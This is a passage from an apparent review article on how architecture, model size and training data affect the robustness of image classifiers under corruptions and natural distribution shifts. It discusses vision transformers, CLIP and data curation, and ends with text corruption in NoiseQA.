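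Design changes can also improve robustness without improving ID accuracy. Multiscale networks process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in every layer, whereas a typical convolutional network gradually builds up a representation of the whole image. Two multiscale networks, MSDNet and Multigrid, had mCEs of 73.6 and 73.3, better than ResNet-50's 76.7, even though their clean error was slightly higher at 24.6%. Multigrid did especially well on noise, perhaps because processing the coarse version makes it less sensitive to disturbances in single pixels.

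Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether a network's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly, for example when it shifts by one pixel. They measured how often the answer changed from one frame to the next and divided that rate by AlexNet's. The average fell from 56.4% for DenseNet-121 to 46.9% for DenseNet-161, and from 52.4% for ResNeXt-50 to 43.2% for ResNeXt-101. The multiscale networks were not noticeably more stable, so a design that helps with heavy corruption does not necessarily help with small changes.

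### Natural shifts follow ID accuracy more closely

Taori and colleagues found that changing the architecture did little to improve accuracy under natural shifts beyond what the higher ID accuracy predicted. The table compares natural shifts with corruptions using their results for individual networks. It gives average accuracy over all the corruptions in the study, and effective robustness on the remade ImageNet test set.

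| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy under corruption (%) | Effective robustness, remade test set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 21.6 | −0.28 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2 | 37.9 | +0.18 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 43.5 | +0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 49.4 | +0.13 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 46.1 | +0.01 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | +0.27 |
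| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | 60.3 | +0.17 |

VGG-19 (here with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network) and DenseNet-121 have almost the same ID accuracy, but DenseNet-121 is 5.6 points more accurate on corrupted images. On the remade test set, both are within 0.2 points of the trend. Making the DenseNet larger left its effective robustness unchanged at +0.13. ResNet-152's effective robustness was about one point higher than ResNet-50's, a small gain compared with the accuracy that all these networks lose on the new photographs.

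Newer networks are still a reasonable choice. EfficientNet-B5 is far more accurate than AlexNet on the remade test set, as its ID accuracy predicts.

Hendrycks and Dietterich had found something similar when they tested networks on unfamiliar kinds of animals and objects. They retrained the last layer of trained ImageNet networks to sort images into 25 broad types, such as birds, using only some subtypes of each. They then tested the networks on subtypes absent from training. Accuracy was noticeably lower on the new subtypes, and the different architectures stayed close to a common trend.

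### Size and self-attention as separate hypotheses

Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because each used too few datasets. They therefore tested several possible remedies, including larger models and self-attention, on multiple distribution shifts. Self-attention lets a network relate distant parts of an image. The researchers tested it by adding small modules, called CBAM and SE, to ordinary convolutional networks.

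ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. Real Blurry Images consists of 1,000 photographs that were already blurry when collected. DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothing, and its test images differ from its training images in the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. This dataset uses mean average precision (mAP), a score for images that can have several correct labels.

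| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 with self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, mCE (lower is better) | 76.7 | 69.3 | 70.0 |
| Real Blurry Images, error (%) | 58.7 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R, error (%) | 63.9 | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| ImageNet-A, error (%) | 97.8 | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| DeepFashion Remixed, mAP (higher is better) | 55.1 | 57.1 | 55.3 |

The self-attention column gives results for CBAM, except on DeepFashion Remixed, where it gives results for SE. ResNet-152 beats ResNet-50 on every test, but this alone does not show that size helps beyond raising ID accuracy. On DeepFashion Remixed, the ID score rose from 77.6 to 80.0, slightly more than the OOD score did, so the paper counts this dataset as lacking evidence that size has an effect.

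The evidence from ImageNet-R is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper treats size as helpful because the generalization gap shrank from 56.0 to 51.9 points, but the gap can also shrink along the ordinary trend. Accuracy on photographs of the same 200 categories rose from 92.1% to 93.2%. If the trend had a slope of one on the logit scale, this gain would predict 39.9% on ImageNet-R for the larger network, ResNet-152. It scored 41.3%, an advantage of about 1.4 points that would disappear if the slope were about 1.35. Taori and colleagues later added ImageNet-R to their comparison and found that it broadly followed the same pattern as the other natural dataset shifts.

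Self-attention can improve a network's ID accuracy and its robustness to corruptions while making it worse at recognizing paintings and toys. Adding an SE module to ResNet-50 reduced its mCE from 76.7 to 68.2, slightly more than increasing its depth to 152 layers did. But adding SE to ResNet-152 raised its error rate on ImageNet-R from 58.7% to 60.0%, even though its ID error fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The same happened with ResNet-101 and a version of ResNeXt-101.

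ImageNet-A is a poor test of size or architecture in this comparison because its photographs were selected from those a ResNet-50 misclassified, and ResNet-50 is also the baseline.

### Vision transformers and unmatched comparisons

The largest recent change in architecture is the vision transformer, introduced in 2020. It cuts an image into square patches and uses self-attention in each block to combine information from all of them. A convolutional filter often covers only three by three positions, so a convolutional network needs many layers to combine information from opposite corners of an image.

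Bhojanapalli and colleagues reported in 2021 that transformers were considerably more robust than convolutional networks when pretrained on enough data. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that such comparisons changed several things at once. Researchers often compared a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a transformer that has about 86 million. The networks could also differ in training images, length of training and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). Any of these differences can affect accuracy under a distribution shift, so researchers cannot tell from such a comparison how much the architecture contributed.

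Comparing the robustness of two architectures can be misleading when the models were trained differently. In one experiment, an attacker pasted small textured patches onto the images. A transformer called DeiT-S classified 47.7% of the altered images correctly and a ResNet-50 only 19.7%, although both were about 77% accurate on clean images. But DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation, including CutMix, which pastes parts of one image into another, and the ResNet had not. When the ResNet trained with CutMix and one other augmentation method, its accuracy on the altered images rose to 52.4%, higher than the transformer's.

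In a second experiment, after both networks had adversarial training, the transformer withstood a strong set of attacks on 35.5% of the images and the ResNet on 26.4%. The difference vanished when the ResNet used the transformer's activation function, a simple formula that each unit applies to its input. The transformer's apparent advantage therefore came from its activation function rather than from its architecture as a whole.

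### A matched comparison

For corruptions and other shifts, part of the transformer's advantage remained in a fairer comparison. Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S, a transformer, and ResNet-50 on ImageNet alone. DeiT-S has about 22 million parameters, slightly fewer than ResNet-50. They also searched for the training recipe that made the ResNet most robust. They tested both networks on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures in photographs with those of artworks but keeps the shapes.

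| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | Stylized-ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, usual recipe | 76.9 | 57.9 | 3.2 | 8.3 |
| ResNet-50, transformer's recipe | 76.3 | 55.6 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7 | 52.3 | 6.3 | 10.8 |
| DeiT-S | 76.8 | 48.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| ResNet-101, longer training | 80.2 | 45.8 | 17.6 | 11.9 |
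| DeiT-S, longer training | 79.9 | 42.8 | 19.2 | 15.1 |
| ResNet-200, longer training | 82.1 | 40.8 | 23.8 | 13.6 |
| DeiT-B, longer training | 81.8 | 38.0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

The paper calls its ImageNet-C scores mCE, but they appear to be plain error rates, not divided by AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results imply an average error of about 61% for ResNet-50, which is close to the paper's 57.9 and far from their own mCE of 76.7. The paper's scores should not be compared with their mCE scores.

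DeiT-S beat every version of ResNet-50, but a better training recipe for the ResNet cut the transformer's lead by more than half on two tests, from 9.9 to 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and from 4.7 to 2.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Bai and colleagues concluded that the architecture was the key and that the choice of recipe had only subtle effects, but their results suggest that the recipe mattered more than that.

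Training the ResNet with the transformer's exact recipe would have been unfair to the ResNet. The transformer's optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, lowered the ResNet's clean accuracy and raised its ImageNet-C error by 2.4 points. A fair comparison needs a recipe that suits each architecture, so the recipes may have to differ.

With longer training, DeiT-S became more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, so the team compared it with ResNet-101, which has twice as many parameters as DeiT-S. DeiT-S still had a 3.0-point lower error rate on ImageNet-C. Its lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points, which fits the suspicion that this dataset is especially biased against ResNet-50.

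They also tried to pass on the transformer's robustness through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. A ResNet-50 that learned from DeiT-S still had an ImageNet-C error of 54.2%, while a DeiT-S that learned from a ResNet-50 had 49.3%, so robustness depended more on the network's own design than on its teacher. A hybrid with convolutional layers followed by transformer layers was between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S in robustness on Stylized-ImageNet and ImageNet-A.

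### Convolutional networks with transformer features

These experiments tie robustness to the whole transformer design, which has many parts besides self-attention. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) tested some of these other parts by adding them to convolutional networks. The results led Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, who worked on both this study and the 2021 comparison, to revise the earlier conclusion about self-attention.

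The team first updated the basic building block of ResNet in four different ways, which made the networks as accurate as DeiT-S on clean images. With the same training recipe for all, these networks still had ImageNet-C error rates of 47.7% to 50.1%, against 42.8% for DeiT-S. They then made three changes:

- The first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels, as a transformer does, in place of small overlapping windows.
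- Later filters cover 7 by 7 or 11 by 11 positions instead of 3 by 3, so that each one sees more of the image.
- Each block has only one activation layer and one normalization layer instead of three of each.

The patches alone had a large effect. In one network, they reduced the ImageNet-C error from 50.1% to 44.3% and raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 41.3% to 44.8%, even though accuracy on clean images fell from 79.7% to 78.5%. We would expect an ordinary model that became less accurate on clean images to do worse under both shifts.

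The table shows the best of the four networks before and after all three changes. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet categories.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (%) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | ImageNet-Sketch accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 42.8 | 41.9 | 29.1 |
| Updated ResNet | 79.7 | 47.9 | 42.9 | 30.8 |
| Updated ResNet with all three changes | 79.2 | 40.9 | 48.7 | 35.2 |

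The final network has no self-attention, yet it is more robust than DeiT-S on all three shifts. This is strong evidence that self-attention is not necessary to match the transformer's robustness. It doesn't show that self-attention adds nothing to a transformer's robustness, because the team did not test a transformer with it removed.

The second row also shows that transformers are not more robust to every kind of shift. Before the three changes, the updated ResNet was clearly worse than DeiT-S on corruptions but slightly better on renditions and sketches. The same pattern appears among larger networks. DeiT-B and ResNet-200 are about equally accurate on clean images. DeiT-B has the lower ImageNet-C error (37.9% against 42.2%), but ResNet-200 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet-R (45.1% against 44.7%) and on sketches (34.5% against 32.0%).

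Wang and colleagues also built larger versions of their networks, and most of these larger versions beat DeiT-B on every shift. That comparison is weaker evidence about architecture because the larger networks were trained with a different recipe.

### What the vision results support

There is good evidence that both size and architecture can improve robustness to corruptions beyond what ID accuracy explains. Larger DenseNets, ResNeXts and ResNets lost less accuracy under corruption than smaller ones, and networks with nearly equal clean accuracy differed by several points on corrupted images. However, the CNS-Bench results for DeiT3 transformers suggest that the effect of size may not hold for every family.

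For natural shifts, larger networks do better mainly because they are more accurate in general. Size shows little sign of helping further on the remade ImageNet test set or DeepFashion Remixed, and its small extra benefit on ImageNet-R may only reflect the slope of the trend. Architecture also makes almost no difference on the remade test set at a given ID accuracy. It can matter more when images look very different from ordinary photographs. Patches and larger filters improved results on renditions and sketches, even without a transformer, while SE modules made results on renditions worse.

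ID accuracy predicts performance on noisy or blurred images less reliably than performance on new photographs of familiar objects, so candidate classifiers are worth testing directly on noisy and blurred images. These conclusions rest mostly on networks trained on ImageNet alone, and the largest transformer in the matched comparisons, DeiT-B, has only about 86 million parameters. Many larger image models were also trained on far more data, so it is harder to attribute their robustness to size or design.

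## How does training data affect the robustness of image classifiers?

Some image classifiers were trained on hundreds of times more images than the standard ImageNet training set contains, and a few of them are more accurate under natural shifts than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. The extra images usually also come from different sources and show different things, so the gain could be due to their number, variety or origin.

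### Far more data, small gains

Taori and colleagues compared 30 models trained on substantially more data than ImageNet's 1.3 million images. The extra data helped unevenly on the remade ImageNet test set, as four of these models show.

| Model | Additional training data | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images from 11,000 categories instead of 1,000 | +2.1 |
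| ResNeXt | 1 billion Instagram images | +1.5 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million images collected by Google | +1.1 |
| ResNet-101 | The same 300 million images | −0.23 |

Even the positive values are small, since Noisy Student still lost about 8 points of accuracy on the new photographs. They also don't increase with the amount of data. ResNet-152 had the largest gain of the four but the least extra data, since the whole ImageNet collection has only about 14 million images.

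Two models learned from the same 300 million images, but only one, Noisy Student, became more robust. It used self-training, in which an existing classifier labels the images used to train the next one. Taori and colleagues suggest that the variety or quality of the labels may matter, but the two models differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this.

Extra data made a much larger difference on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. The best model had an effective robustness of 29.1 points, but again some models with extra data gained little.

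### Fewer images from the same source

Taori and colleagues isolated the effect of quantity by training classifiers on random subsets of ImageNet, from half of the images down to one thirty-second. A random subset has fewer images but the same mix of subjects, styles and photographers. Classifiers trained on fewer images were less accurate on both the original and the remade test set, but their effective robustness did not change.

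They then trained classifiers on 500, 250 or 125 of the 1,000 categories and tested all of them on the same 125. Accuracy changed again, but effective robustness did not.

These experiments show why researchers should distinguish a dataset's size from its variety. Doubling a dataset with more images of the same kind moves a model along the usual trend, but adding a billion Instagram images also changes the kinds of images the model is trained on. Researchers who compare only the totals may attribute an effect of the images' content to their number.

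However, the experiments never used more than the standard ImageNet training set, and Taori and colleagues note that more data might start to help only once ID accuracy is close to its maximum. Models trained on the subsets were also tested only on the remade test set, where even changing the data source had small effects.

### CLIP

Much larger gains came with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a vision-language model from OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

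CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the other does the same with a text. In training, the model receives N pairs at a time and learns to give matching images and texts similar vectors. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and text j, multiplied by a scaling factor that the model also learns. Training minimizes

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ)) + ln(exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ))].

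The first logarithm reflects how clearly the right text for image i stands out among all N texts, and the second reflects how clearly the right image for text i stands out among all N images. This kind of loss is called contrastive. With N = 32,768, the model has to distinguish the right text for each image from 32,767 wrong ones.

For zero-shot classification, a user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a banana". CLIP then predicts the category whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

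The table compares the best zero-shot CLIP model with two of the strongest earlier models, both of which were trained on ImageNet and extra data. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | ImageNet | Remade test set | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 88.3 | 80.2 | 68.5 | 74.7 | 47.6 |
| ResNeXt (Instagram) | 86.4 | 78.0 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 59.1 |
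| Zero-shot CLIP | 76.2 | 70.1 | 72.3 | 88.9 | 60.2 |

CLIP is 12 points less accurate than Noisy Student on ImageNet but more accurate on ObjectNet, renditions and sketches. On the remade test set it is less accurate than both earlier models, though its accuracy is only 6 points lower than on ImageNet, about half the drop of most ImageNet classifiers.

Across seven natural distribution shifts, zero-shot CLIP models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under the shift by up to 75%. Part of this improvement comes from CLIP's ability to use each dataset's own category names, rather than from better recognition of unfamiliar images. For example, one of the video datasets has a "person" category, which ImageNet lacks, so researchers count an ImageNet classifier as correct if it predicts "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver". CLIP can predict "person" directly. Radford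 and colleagues found that using each dataset's own category names raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets.

Most of CLIP's advantage also disappears when researchers fit it to ImageNet's labelled images, so the result applies to zero-shot use.

### Which part of CLIP's training matters?

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the use of language in training, the text prompts and the contrastive loss.

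"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested the effect of language using 463,622 ImageNet photographs that had both category labels and captions. The captions were the photographs' original titles, descriptions and tags from the photo-sharing site Flickr. A CLIP model trained on the images and captions followed roughly the same trend on most natural shifts as an ordinary classifier trained on the same images and their labels, and both were far below OpenAI's CLIP. Initializing the new CLIP model with the text network from OpenAI's trained model improved its accuracy, but not its effective robustness.

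A second experiment removed most of the language from a dataset that does produce robust models. YFCC-15M contains nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images. The team took a network trained on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under the shifts. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness. The captions were still useful for assigning labels, but simply searching them for category names was enough.

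The prompts and the training loss also had little effect on robustness. In over a hundred tests with different prompt templates and category names, some prompts raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy. Mixing random guesses into the model's predictions would raise effective robustness by as much for the same drop in accuracy. Image-only models trained on ImageNet with contrastive and similar methods had little or no effective robustness.

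This leaves the source of the images as the best explanation. Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness specifically to the source's greater diversity. But their experiments compare ImageNet with YFCC, which differ in many ways, and never vary diversity alone, so they show that the choice of images matters but not which property of the images is responsible.

Their argument that dataset size doesn't explain robustness relies on the earlier experiments with random subsets, which were small by CLIP's standards. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) provides evidence at a larger scale. It compares accuracy on photographs that have a particular feature, such as an unusual pose or background, to accuracy on all photographs. CLIP models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion images from LAION, a public web collection,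 followed the same trend, while models trained on OpenAI's own collection followed a different one.

### The reference test can favour CLIP

Effective robustness depends on the ID test, and ImageNet is not really in-distribution for a model that never trained on it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using the remade ImageNet test set to measure OOD accuracy. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when compared at equal ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models mostly looked more robust when compared at equal accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

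A model does especially well on a test drawn from its own training source, so the trend predicts a high OOD accuracy for it. A model from elsewhere has a lower score on that test and an easier prediction to beat. Shi and colleagues therefore predict OOD accuracy from both tests together:

logit(acc_OOD) = w₁ · logit(acc_ImageNet) + w₂ · logit(acc_YFCC) + b,

where they fit w₁, w₂ and b to a large set of models. Some of these models learned from mixtures of the two datasets, which gives the fit more combinations of scores to work with.

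ImageNet-trained models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on one remade CIFAR-10 test set when their accuracy on it was predicted from CIFAR-10 accuracy alone, but only 0.6 points when the prediction used both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy. The gains of CLIP-like models over ImageNet models also shrank when both were used. Some of CLIP's apparent robustness may therefore come from ImageNet classifiers being specialized in ImageNet. CLIP is still more accurate on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R than models with much higher ImageNet scores.

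### Different sources help with different shifts

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compared six sources of training data for CLIP models: YFCC, LAION, Conceptual Captions (images with web descriptions), Reddit posts, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. All the models used the same ResNet-50 image network, and each source provided between 5 and 15 million image-text pairs.

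No source was best for every shift. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while the Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did best on renditions. On the remade ImageNet test set, all six sources followed the same trend. The carefully curated Wikipedia data did not consistently beat sources with minimal filtering.

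Radford and colleagues had seen similar differences in ordinary zero-shot accuracy when they trained the same network on YFCC and on an equally large subset of their own dataset. Average accuracy over their tests was almost the same, at 29.6% and 30.0%. But the network trained on YFCC recognized 48.6% of flowers, compared with 21.7% for the other network, and only 3.8% of car models, compared with 10.9%. They suspect that YFCC has more photographs of flowers and fewer of cars.

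Nguyen and colleagues found that mixing two data sources did not combine their strengths. Training on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION gave effective robustness between that of training on 15 million pairs from either source alone. As they changed the proportions, the trend moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Using all 30 million pairs did not help either, as the models stayed on nearly the same line as those trained on the 15-million mixture.

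For any one shift, the best single source beat the mixture, which is evidence that more variety doesn't always mean more robustness. A mixture can still be a sensible choice when the shift isn't known in advance, because it also does better than the worse source.

### Variety with the amount of data held constant

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the training data directly in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* They trained CLIP models on photographs, with or without images in other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple drawings called quickdraw. The training sets were similar in size. The table shows accuracy on sketches of categories that most of the models had seen only in other styles.

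| Training images | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1 |
| The same, plus sketches of other categories in the test's list of answers | 28.1 |
| The same, but with sketches only of categories outside that list | 36.9 |
| All styles, including sketches of the tested categories | 44.3 |

The model trained on four other styles was 10.6 points more accurate on sketches than the one trained almost only on photographs, though neither had trained on the sketches. The more diverse training data also raised effective robustness. Unlike the mixture of YFCC and LAION, these training sets added entire non-photographic styles.

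Adding sketches of only some of the possible answers lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because the model learned that every sketch belongs to one of them. Sketches of unrelated categories don't teach this false association, and adding them raised accuracy to 36.9%.

Even with varied training data, models still failed on quickdraw images of categories they had not seen in that style. In one test, a model trained on a wide mixture of styles recognized 50.7% of quickdraw images from categories it had seen as quickdraws, but only 1.7% from the others. The network processed these drawings differently from other images, so what it learned from paintings or photographs did not carry over. When styles were added to the training data one at a time, some helped a lot and others slightly reduced accuracy.

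They also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. These classifiers also improved with diversity but did not match CLIP, possibly because captions contain more information than labels. Fang and colleagues' conclusion that language adds almost nothing may therefore not hold for every dataset.

Variety in the pretraining data seems to matter less when a model goes on to learn another task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained networks on different image collections, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 wildlife photographs and tested them on photographs from new cameras. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet images made the networks noticeably more robust than no pretraining, and more images helped further. Pretraining on only 5,000 images gave no benefit.

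With the number of pretraining images fixed at 60,000, it made no difference to robustness whether the dataset had four times as many categories or four times as many images per category. Varying the number of subtypes within each category, such as breeds of dog, had no effect either. Networks pretrained only on objects were as robust at recognizing animals as those pretrained only on animals. However, computer-generated fractals improved robustness much less than the same number of natural photographs.

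The extra images here come from outside the wildlife dataset, so they can teach the network things that its fine-tuning data do not. In the random-subset experiments, where quantity made no difference to effective robustness, the subsets came from the same source as the ID test. The benefit of extra images also has a limit. CLIP models pretrained on 15 million or 400 million image-text pairs ended up on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet alone. On some other tasks, such as one with satellite images, pretraining did not change the trend.

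### Robustness on a limited data budget

Evidence from 2022 suggested that robust image classifiers might need hundreds of millions of training images, more than many users can collect. In *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) surveyed more than 200 models and found only three that had at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy under natural shifts. All three were large vision-language models trained on at least 400 million image-text pairs. But these models shared several features, so the survey could not show which features were necessary for robustness.

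The same researchers then reached a different conclusion from controlled experiments. For *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) collected images of 100 ImageNet categories from ImageNet, Flickr and the web. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on different combinations of these images and averaged each classifier's accuracy across four shifted test sets: the remade one, sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A.

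| Training images | Approximate number | ID accuracy (%) | Average OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 categories | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| The same, plus OpenImages (labelled Flickr photographs) | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| ImageNet, 100 categories, plus LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| ImageNet, all 1,000 categories | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| Mixed sources, 100 categories | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
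| Mixed sources with more Flickr images | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |

The classifier trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP model that used a ResNet-50 image network and was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. A ResNet-50 trained on nearly a billion images reached 74%, only about 4 points more. So a few million well-chosen images can be enough if the task has a limited number of categories.

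Feuer and colleagues emphasize the amount of data, but their results show that its source matters too. With 1.2 million images, mixed sources gave 15 points more OOD accuracy than ImageNet alone, despite lower ID accuracy. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because all the mixed images show the 100 tested categories, while ImageNet spreads its images over 1,000. The two smaller combinations are easier to compare. Their ID accuracy is nearly equal, but the one with LAION images is 5.9 points more accurate under the shifts. It also has twice as many images, but more images from a single source would normally raise ID accuracy too.

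### Work on data curation since 2025

Recent studies emphasize choosing data carefully over collecting more of it. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and different training sets. Training on carefully combined sources gave the best resistance to every type of attack tested, while training on a very large collection without quality control brought little benefit. The choice of training set mattered less on ImageNet-R, where all four models had failure rates between 6.3% and 9.5%.

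*20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) changed only the training data of models that answer questions about images, keeping the architecture, training procedure and amount of compute fixed. The curation removed duplicates, filtered out poor examples, added synthetic ones and matched the data to target distributions. Average accuracy on 20 tests rose by 11.7 to 14.0 points, depending on model size. This shows how much curation can improve performance, but it is weak evidence about OOD generalization, because the paper doesn't compare accuracy to an ID trend and some of the gain may come from training on data more like the tests.

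The training method can also matter when the data stay the same. *CNS-Bench* found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet made a vision transformer more robust. Self-supervised pretraining, which uses the images without their labels, improved robustness even more.

Researchers still lack an agreed measure of variety. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, note that papers often leave "diversity" undefined or define it differently. On chest X-rays, measures of how varied a dataset's images are had a limited correlation with classifier performance. A measure that compares the images with a reference set correlated more strongly. A radiology expert considered differences between scanners the main source of variety in practice, and counting diseases or patients would not capture those differences.

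### More, more varied or different data?

The best-supported claim is that a classifier's robustness depends on the source of its training data. Models trained on YFCC, LAION and ImageNet follow different trends on several natural shifts, and the best source depends on the shift. More data from the same source usually makes a classifier more accurate on both familiar and shifted images, but it has not raised effective robustness in the controlled zero-shot and ImageNet experiments. When a model is pretrained for a later task, however, more pretraining data does raise effective robustness, up to a point.

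More varied training data help if the added images share features with the shifted test images, as paintings and clip art do with sketches. Variety alone doesn't reliably help, because mixing sources can dilute the most useful one. For a classifier expected to face drawings or unusual viewpoints, it therefore makes sense to look for training images with those features before collecting more of the same photographs.

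## Does resistance to artificial corruptions predict resistance to natural shifts?

Blurring an image or misspelling a word is easy, but building a natural dataset requires people to find and label examples. If models that resist corruptions also resisted natural shifts, tests on corrupted data could replace tests on natural data. They usually can't in vision, and nobody seems to have checked properly whether they can in text.

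### Corrupted images and new photographs

For each ImageNet classifier in their study that had some robustness treatment or extra training data, Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness twice, once from its average accuracy on corrupted images and once from its accuracy on the remade ImageNet test set. The correlation between the two was r = 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24² ≈ 0.06). With adversarial attacks in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05, which is practically zero.

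The correlation is low partly because the models differed little in their resistance to the natural shift. Many of them did much better on corrupted images than their in-distribution accuracy predicted, but hardly any were more than two points above the trend on the remade test set. The practical conclusion for a developer is still that training that helped with blur and noise did little for new photographs.

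An average over many corruptions could hide one that predicts well, so the team also checked each corruption individually. None consistently predicted robustness across the natural shifts. Brightness and Gaussian blur came closest for shifts between datasets, but classifiers trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets.

One partial exception is that adversarially trained models show effective robustness on video frames. This is plausible because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, much as attacked images differ from the originals. The models' effective robustness also averaged 4.9 points on the second video dataset, but there too adversarial training slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst frames, by an average of 0.7 points.

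The results on the renditions in ImageNet-R are more encouraging. DeepAugment distorts training images by passing them through image-processing networks with altered weights, and AugMix blends several altered copies of an image. Together they gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on the renditions than its counterpart without adversarial training. These methods probably help because they disturb the fine texture of photographs, which paintings and embroideries lack. If so, artificial changes are useful when they resemble the natural shift in some relevant way.

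Robustness to natural shifts doesn't guarantee resistance to corruptions either. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) tested zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and adversarial attacks. CLIP was clearly more robust than standard ImageNet models on the natural shifts, but not on the synthetic shifts or the attacks.

### What is a corrupted text?

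A corruption can change a pixel's value by an amount too small to see, but text is discrete, so even the smallest edit changes a whole character. Most language models also split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and represent each token, rather than each letter, as a vector, so one wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones.

Take the question "What has a Lama determined to do?", which Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, turned into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?" by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. A model would process it roughly as follows:

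1. Only 3 of the 26 letters are wrong, but they affect three of the seven words.
2. "Wjat" and "Lsma" are not words, so the tokenizer probably splits them into fragments such as "W", "j" and "at". "Yo" is a word and may keep a single token, but it is the wrong one.
3. The model looks up the vectors for these tokens, which may have little in common with those for "what", "Lama" and "to".
4. Its later layers use the surrounding words to make up for the damage. "Has a … determined … do?" makes "what" and "to" easy to guess. "Lama" is harder, because the model has to connect the fragments of "Lsma" with the correct spelling in the passage.

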